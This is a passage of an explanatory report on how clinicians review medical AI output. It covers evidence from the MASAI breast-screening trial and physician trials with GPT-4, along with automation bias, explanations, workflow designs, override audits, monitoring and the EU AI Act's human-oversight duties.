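The evidence that AI helps clinicians includes large randomised trials with real patients, while most of the evidence for automation bias and deskilling comes from small experiments and before-and-after comparisons. In the largest trial, radiologists with AI found more breast cancers than those without it and did slightly more than half as much reading. These results count against concluding from the experiments that clinicians work badly with AI.

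### More cancers found with less reading

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The second reading finds some additional cancers but takes up scarce specialists' time. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

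The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with each score meant to cover about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On mammograms that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images without these marks before turning them on. The AI labeled roughly the top 1% of mammograms "extra high risk". The researchers told radiologists to recall the women with this label for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists made the final decision.

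Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
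|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% CI 9% to 51%) and did 44% less reading, with almost no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ (they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue). About half of those 23 were high-grade, which makes them likely to become invasive.

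Interval cancers are a stricter test because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18), so the top of the range fell just inside that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, based on 82 interval cancers against 93, but that difference could easily be chance. The trial shows only that the rate was not much worse with AI.

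The same radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. This gives a weak check on deskilling. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, they should have found fewer cancers in the control group than before the trial. They found 5.0 per 1,000, about the programme's existing rate.

Screening programmes elsewhere have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and that in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised women, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that when AI sorted the mammograms, detection stayed about the same (ratio 1.02,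 95% CI 0.98 to 1.07) and recalls fell by 11%. A hospital that adopts such a system should therefore not expect to find 29% more cancers.

Endoscopists have also found more adenomas with AI in randomised trials of colonoscopy. In Repici and colleagues' 2020 trial of 685 patients, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rate was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. The gain in Repici and colleagues' trial came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

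### Which errors the radiologists caught

Clinicians can do better with AI than without it even if they catch none of the AI's errors. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and two radiologists without AI find 738 of them, in line with the sensitivity in MASAI's control group. Now suppose an AI flags 805 of the same women, and a radiologist recalls exactly those 805. Sensitivity rises to 80.5%, as it did in MASAI, but the radiologist has caught none of the 195 cancers that the AI missed.

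Now suppose a weaker AI flags 700 of the cancers. The radiologist recalls all of those women and also finds 105 of the 300 cancers the AI missed. Sensitivity is again 80.5%, but this radiologist's catch rate is 35%. Reporting only sensitivity would not reveal the difference in catch rate.

The first case is plausible. In another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% CI 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

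MASAI's interim results give some information about the radiologists' own contribution. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, break down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by risk score. This breakdown leaves out 306 women whose mammograms the AI failed to score.

| AI risk score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
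|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |

The radiologists readily rejected the AI's false alarms. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women with the extra-high-risk label, even though their instructions favoured recall, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Screening found no cancer in 354 of the 490, and the radiologists did not recall 301 of those 354 (85%). A few of the 301 may have had cancers that were found later, in which case the radiologists were wrong to overrule the AI, but they were clearly using their own judgement. The experienced readers in the brain-scan and eye-tracking experiments also resisted false marks.

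MASAI provides much less evidence about cancers that the AI missed. If a score of 7 or lower counts as an all-clear, the radiologists found cancer on six mammograms that the AI had wrongly cleared. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many other cancers were visible on the 30,464 mammograms with those scores.

The radiologists also worked in conditions that make such cancers easy to miss. They had to read about 5,000 low-scoring mammograms for each cancer they found, which takes 100 hours at the rate Lång and colleagues assume (50 an hour). The researchers showed radiologists the scores hoping to make them less willing to recall low-risk women and more willing to recall high-risk ones. That may reduce false alarms, but it also makes the radiologist a weaker check on the AI's all-clears.

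Even so, the radiologists recalled 253 women without cancer to find those six. Under the break-even condition for unequal harms, this review was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than about 42 times as harmful as a needless recall, not counting the cost of reading. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists because they recalled some of these women for symptoms, such as a lump, that the AI did not take into account.

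The trial's researchers may eventually estimate a catch rate. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is checking which interval cancers were visible on the original mammograms. The team is also running the AI on the control group's mammograms. This will show whether radiologists find fewer cancers in low-scoring mammograms when they can see the score, which would test for automation bias in a working clinic.

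*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how people respond to an AI's errors. A second reader gave the final opinion on each mammogram after a first reading by either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Automation bias would produce the opposite result. However, overall accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did, because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

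### Good answers that physicians did not use

Physicians sometimes gain little from an AI that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

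The physicians with GPT-4 got little of the benefit it could have given them, and would have scored much higher if they had obtained its best answers and copied them. They may have seen those answers and wrongly overridden them, or they may have asked questions that did not produce them. The trial did not establish which happened.

A second trial found that physicians were willing to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions. They could then revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

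The trial randomised which patient the physicians saw, not whether they had AI, so some might have improved simply by thinking again. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the text summary it was given stated the abnormality on the heart tracing, which physicians had to spot for themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without it.

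The physicians' willingness to take good advice does not show that they would have rejected bad advice. On the first question, only 12% initially gave the correct answer, to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the case to a later version of ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the same stress test, which would have confirmed those physicians' mistake.

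*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues that planted errors in a language model's advice. Physicians given the advice with errors reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice.

In a trial on treatment decisions cited by Goh and colleagues, physicians with a language model did better than those with conventional resources, though no better than the model alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of 45 studies by Jackson, Brown and colleagues, found that AI assistance had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less than inexperienced ones, although not in every study.

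A larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

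This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a reviewer with fixed habits starts to do harm once the AI is accurate enough. It is also consistent with MASAI and the colonoscopy trials, which compared clinicians with and without AI and had no AI-only group.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and both of Goh and colleagues' trials used GPT-4. Much stronger models now exist. Physicians may have learned to use AI better, but the meta-analysis gives reason to expect that reviewers will find it harder to improve on the output of stronger models.

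### Whether the experiments exaggerate the harm

The reader experiments differ from clinical practice in ways that could make AI look more dangerous than it is. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, for example, the AI was simulated and often wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

The high error rate in the experiments exaggerates the total harm. An AI that is wrong in 3% of cases instead of 30% has a tenth as many chances to mislead clinicians. But because of the prevalence effect, the experiments may understate the chance that a clinician misses a given error.

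A simulated AI may make mistakes that no real product would, but the errors in the eye-tracking study came from commercial software. Clinicians may take more care with real patients than in a study where their decisions have no consequences, but they also have less time. Radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

The eye-tracking results and MASAI may both be right. In the eye-tracking study, readers' sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed was 32 percentage points lower with AI than without it. If the loss is just as large in routine screening and the AI misses 10% of all cancers, automation bias would cause readers to miss an additional 3.2% of all cancers. If the AI also helped readers find an additional 11% of the cancers it flagged, overall sensitivity would still rise by 6.7 percentage points, the same as in MASAI.

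$$0.9 \times 11 - 0.1 \times 32 = 6.7$$

These numbers show only that the two results are compatible, but they suggest that the experiments probably overstate how many patients AI harms and not how often a clinician lets a particular error through.

Conditions in MASAI may have been more favourable than in ordinary practice. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and all 16 worked at one unit, where the researchers monitored how many women they recalled. A hospital with less experienced staff and no such monitoring might do worse with the same software.

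### Harm that a large trial can miss

Researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore warns against treating a lack of strong evidence of harm as evidence of safety. MASAI is a partial exception because its researchers chose its sample size to test whether interval cancers increased. Even so, its results are compatible with an interval cancer rate up to 18% higher with AI, or about 17 more cases among the 53,043 women in the AI group.

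A smaller failure to catch the AI's errors could still be a serious failure of review. Suppose radiologists who could not see the AI's scores would have found 12 cancers in the 30,464 low-scoring mammograms, instead of six. Seeing the scores would then have halved the number of wrong all-clears that radiologists caught. But that would mean only six more missed cancers. With around 90 interval cancers in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of ten or more, so even a trial of more than 100,000 women could not reliably detect the difference.

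The total number of missed cancers mattered more to the women in the trial than who missed them, and the AI group did at least about as well on that measure. The radiologists' catch rate would matter much more if the AI got worse. MASAI used one version of one product throughout. If an update made the AI give more cancers low scores, a single radiologist would read most of those mammograms, expecting to find nothing.

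Lång and colleagues recommend that screening programmes monitor the algorithm's performance after adopting it, and warn that good trial results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. The increase in detection grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. More trust would improve results while the AI remained accurate, but would also make radiologists slower to notice if it began to miss more cancers.

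## Training, explanations and changes to the workflow

Hospitals can try to help clinicians review AI answers better by training them, having the AI explain its answers, or changing when and how clinicians see those answers. Each of these makes review a better safeguard only if the benefit of catching more AI errors outweighs the harm of changing more correct answers to wrong ones. Most trials report a single average score, so readers have to infer how often clinicians did each from the trial's other measurements.

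### Twenty hours of AI-literacy teaching

Qazi and colleagues planted errors that misled physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

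Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After adjustment, the gap in first-choice accuracy was 18.3 percentage points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include three cases on which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians whose advice contained planted errors were right on about 62% of the other three. This figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other.

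*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial cannot measure the effect of the course, because every participant had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise physicians to take the course or not, then compare how much wrong advice and how much right advice each group rejected.

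The trial shows that physicians remained vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of teaching. This is a poor sign for the EU AI Act, which relies on overseers being aware of the bias. A single lecture is unlikely to do better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before working through a case with a chatbot, but did not reliably distinguish the AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

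Teaching clinicians where a particular tool fails may be more useful than teaching them about bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that training aimed only at reducing doctors' cognitive biases has had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge cause diagnostic errors about as much as biases do. If the endocrinologist learns that her thyroid tool often misjudges nodules in scarred tissue, she knows which answers to examine closely. Her catch rate could rise without her becoming more suspicious of the tool's other answers. She would have to learn its weaknesses again whenever an update changed them.

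### Explanations that exposed the fault

An explanation could help a clinician see that an AI reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

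Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The other figures come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

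| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike the AI-literacy trial, this experiment has a baseline without AI, so it shows that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate than they were on their own.

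The explanations failed even though they showed what was wrong with the model. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw bone highlighted in a diagnosis of pneumonia had good reason to discount the model's answer, but she had to recognise the highlighting as a sign of a fault. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Even a clinician who recognised the fault would have had to work out the diagnosis herself.

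Explanations in words may work differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases to diagnose. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table gives a range wherever the researchers reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

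| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

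The study's figures offer little support for that. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They were more willing to accept correct diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 gave slightly more correct diagnoses when it reasoned that way. The format therefore seems to have lowered the false override rate and left the catch rate about the same. That may be useful to a hospital, but it doesn't make the radiologist a better safeguard. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists.

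The list of five diagnoses did much worse, perhaps because a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so the cases themselves may explain some of the differences between formats.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Explanations should help most when they make an answer easier for a clinician to check than to work out herself. If a thyroid tool's explanation for flagging a nodule is that it has tiny calcifications along its lower edge, the endocrinologist knows where to look and can check for them in seconds. If the explanation is that the nodule's texture resembles that of known cancers, she still has to assess the whole nodule, and when she is busy she will probably accept the flag instead.

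*Augmentation or erosion?* uses this idea to explain why AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked area, but checking a fluent diagnostic argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. The review presents this as a hypothesis. Consistent with this hypothesis, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

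Even an easy check is useful only if the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Many explanation methods approximate that reasoning after the model has made its prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that small changes to the input can alter such explanations, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. The endocrinologist might find calcifications where the explanation indicated, even though the tool had flagged the nodule for another reason.

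Longer explanations also take more time to read. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the shortest format. At 250 words a minute, a radiologist with 50 cases a day would spend about 25 minutes reading the additional text. Explanations don't solve the problem of missed findings either, because an AI can't explain a cancer it hasn't detected.

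A simpler cue can show clinicians which answers need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six fictional patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour showing how reliable the advice on each case was. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

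Unlike a general warning, a signal that differs from case to case can help physicians catch more errors without making them distrust all the advice. But the researchers produced the score by averaging the ratings of three other language models, and they had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share those errors. In practice, different language models may make errors on the same patients, and the light would then be green on some of the most dangerous advice. This is a general problem with using AI to help people review AI.

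### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot simply adopt the AI's, and any disagreement between the two diagnoses becomes obvious. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Software can also impose a short delay or show the AI's answer only on request.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after they answer. The 70 US physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with theirs. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others answered alone, saw the AI's analysis and then kept or revised their answers. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% for their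 initial answers. The three-point difference between the groups was not significant (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6).

This is weak evidence against deciding first. GPT-4 alone scored 87% on these cases, so physicians who kept their own answers would usually lose points. Any benefit of deciding first should appear when the AI is wrong, and the researchers planted no errors. Among physicians who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's output and rose in 52.

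Earlier experiments suggest that deciding first helps with some errors. Intensive-care physicians who had just chosen their own dose stopped most of the extreme doses an AI recommended. Pathology experts who had estimated tumour cells on their own two weeks earlier still moved almost halfway towards the AI's estimates. A prior decision may protect clinicians from advice far from their own answer, but much less from advice that differs only moderately.

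Physicians assigned to decide first averaged 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who saw the AI first, but the difference was not significant. Six of the 43 physicians in the decide-first group did not follow the procedure on every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. When Everett and colleagues excluded them, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. For a physician with 20 patients a day, that would add about half an hour.

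The physicians did not seem to mind deciding before they saw the AI's answer. Of those who decided first, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they were paid volunteers in a session with a facilitator, and even then some skipped the step. Software could withhold the AI's answer until physicians entered their own, although a physician in a hurry could enter anything just to see it.

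The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced GPT-4 despite instructions to disregard it. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake makes her more confident in it. To avoid this, the software should produce the AI's analysis without the physician's answer and hide that analysis until she has given hers.

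Showing advice only on request has not been enough by itself to prevent automation bias. The physicians in the AI-literacy trial could ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores.

Hospitals could also make reviewers accountable for accuracy. However, imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference in the cockpit research described earlier, and a small bonus for accuracy did not help crowdworkers who checked an AI's figures. Hospitals would need to count the correct AI answers that a clinician changed, because holding her responsible only for the AI errors she let through would give her a reason to override more often.

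However, the paperwork encourages the endocrinologist to accept the AI's recommendations, because only overrides have to be documented. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports a proposal that clinicians record their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, and that the recommendation itself not count as a reason. This would remove the imbalance, but clinicians would have to document every case.

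### Independent second readers

A second reviewer can make review better or worse, depending on how many reviewers have to agree to override the AI. The table uses the hypothetical endocrinologist, who catches 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, and adds colleagues who perform equally well. It assumes their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for overriding the AI | Catch rate | False override rate | Joint error if the AI is wrong 10% of the time | Joint error if the AI is wrong 2% of the time |
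|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Either of two can override | 75% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Both must agree to override | 25% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| A third settles disagreements | 50% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

If either of two reviewers can override the tool, they catch more errors, but the joint error rate rises. A third reviewer leaves the catch rate at 50% and removes most of the false overrides. Review then reduces errors even for the tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, whereas a single reviewer almost tripled that tool's error rate.

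The extra accuracy takes much more work. With the 10% tool, 1,000 cases would need 2,000 initial reviews and about 136 decisions by a third person. In breast screening, the MASAI trial used AI to save the work of second readings.

Assuming that two reviewers make independent errors is also optimistic, because reviewers find the same cases difficult, and two people who have seen the same AI answer can make the same mistake because of it. It may be better for one of them to work without the AI. When readers in the eye-tracking study of mammograms could not see the AI's marks, they found far more of the cancers it had missed. A reader without the AI would also keep practising the unaided skill that a clinic needs if the AI fails.

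### Planted errors and override rates

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians catch AI errors by planting a few outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many the clinicians correct. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they inserted mammograms with known results into radiologists' normal workload. The software would have to withdraw each planted error before it could affect a patient's care.

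It takes many planted errors to estimate a clinician's catch rate reliably. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. But if one case in 100 contains a planted error, a clinician who reviews 50 cases a day would take 200 working days to see 100 planted errors. A hospital would get a useful figure for a department much sooner than for an individual.

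The planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones. Clinicians who stop a tenfold overdose may still accept a plausible but wrong dose. The tests also make errors more common, which might lead reviewers to catch more of them but also to override more correct answers. None of the clinical experiments described so far tested such a programme in routine AI review, so its effects on error detection and mistaken overrides are unknown.

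Counting overrides is much easier, because the software can record them automatically. The override rate is

$$a \cdot c + (1-a) \cdot f,$$

where $a$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false override rate. Very different reviewers can produce the same number, as these invented examples show.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Joint error rate |
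|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 20% | 4% |
| 2% | 50% | 19.4% | 20% | 20% |

An override rate alone does not show how well clinicians review an AI tool's output. If they override 2% of its recommendations, they may be catching every error a good tool makes or accepting nearly everything from a mediocre one. At 20%, they may be correcting a bad tool's errors or rejecting a good tool's correct advice. If a hospital set a target for overrides, clinicians could meet it without catching a single error. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats override rates as a possible safety indicator that researchers have yet to validate.

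An audit has to establish whether the clinician or the AI was right. The auditor, such as a senior radiologist, should judge a sample of cases without knowing the AI's answers or whether the first clinician overrode them. Otherwise the AI's answers may influence the audit too.

An auditor needs to examine accepted answers as well as overrides, and the accepted answers take far more work. With the 2% tool, the hypothetical endocrinologist overrides 59 of 1,000 answers and is wrong about 49 of those, so even a small sample of her overrides would reveal a problem. The 941 answers she accepts include only ten errors, so the auditor would have to read about 300 of them to find three.

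### Monitoring across many patients

Some failures, like the sepsis model's, become visible only when someone compares results across many patients. This monitoring can lead the hospital to repair, restrict or stop using the tool, which reduces the number of errors that reach clinicians. It doesn't help them catch a larger share of the errors that still reach them.

With the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a clinician looking at one 85-year-old patient could easily accept a diagnosis based on bone density, but an analyst who compared a model's diagnoses with confirmed ones for each age group could see that it performed poorly on older patients. Gaube and colleagues likewise assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to people who review data collected over days or weeks.

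A rise in a tool's error rate is easier to detect at sites that check more results. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a hospital that checks 1,000 results a month should see about 40 errors instead of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A clinic that checks 100 would see about four instead of two and could not distinguish this from normal monthly variation, so small clinics would need to pool their results.

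Monitoring is also slow when a tool's errors take time to become apparent. Interval cancers may appear up to two years after a mammogram, so a hospital that waited for them would learn of a faulty update long after installing it. The hospital could watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden change in the share of patients the tool flags. The cause might be a change in the patients rather than the tool, but the hospital would have a reason to check.

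### Letting a validated system act alone

A hospital can consider removing human review if it adds little or makes results worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The trial involved 900 people with diabetes, and the system gave its result without a specialist checking the images at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

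If 200 of 1,000 people screened have the disease, a system with these rates would miss 26 of them and wrongly flag 74 of the other 800, an overall error rate of about 10%. A reviewer with the hypothetical endocrinologist's rates would reduce that only to 9.5%, and would have to look at every image to do so.

The trial tested the system's accuracy but did not compare it with a system that had a human reviewer. A specialist might have caught more than half of its errors. The trial therefore supports letting the system screen people where the alternative is no screening or a long wait, but it doesn't show that removing a good reviewer would be harmless. The task is also unusually suitable for use without a reviewer because, unlike suggesting diagnoses for any patient who walks in, it involves a narrow question with an answer that researchers can verify.

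People would still do much of the work around such a system. Staff would need to recognise when an image was too poor to grade and arrange another examination. An eye specialist would examine the 248 people the system flagged and could correct the 74 false alarms before treating anyone. Nobody would automatically re-examine the 752 people it cleared, including the 26 with the disease, so the clinic would need to repeat the screening at intervals and have specialists check a random sample of the images it had cleared.

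Someone would also have to monitor the error rate and have the authority to switch the system off. If it were switched off, the clinic would need people who could read the images themselves. The clinic could maintain that skill by having them read the random sample without seeing the system's answers.

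## Legal duties that rest on human review

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, a category that includes most AI-enabled medical devices. The Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the thyroid clinic, the company that makes the tool is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Neither has an explicit duty to measure how many of the tool's errors the endocrinologist catches.

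### What the company and the hospital must do

Article 14 contains the provider's duties, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the product, such as hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has entered her own, and can also specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, such as a second reading.

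Under Article 26(2), the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These requirements are close to the conditions for meaningful review in the commentary that Duke Health summarised, but they don't mention time. A hospital could train the endocrinologist and give her the right to override the tool, then book so many patients that she has no time to look at any nodule twice. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

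The hospital must also monitor the tool, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. These duties could help with failures that can't be seen in any single case, such as the Epic Sepsis Model's, but only if someone compares results across patients.

Providers must declare the AI's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not the accuracy of clinicians who use it. Two thyroid tools with the same accuracy could therefore look equally good to a hospital, even if one tool's design made its errors much harder to notice.

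Providers and deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because an interval cancer can appear up to two years after the mammogram. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the record of what the AI showed before anyone knew that the radiologist had missed a cancer. Laws on medical records may require the hospital to keep the logs longer.

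### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The clinical evidence is much more relevant to some of these abilities than to others.

| Overseers must be able to | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Clinicians who saw one patient at a time could not judge how poorly a sepsis model performed |
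| Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when the advice contained errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations that exposed a model's fault did not significantly reduce the harm from its wrong advice |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clinicians were free to reject wrong advice, but their catch rates ranged from about 20% to 83% |
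| Intervene in the system or stop it | The experiments did not test this, though clinicians may work less well once the system is off |

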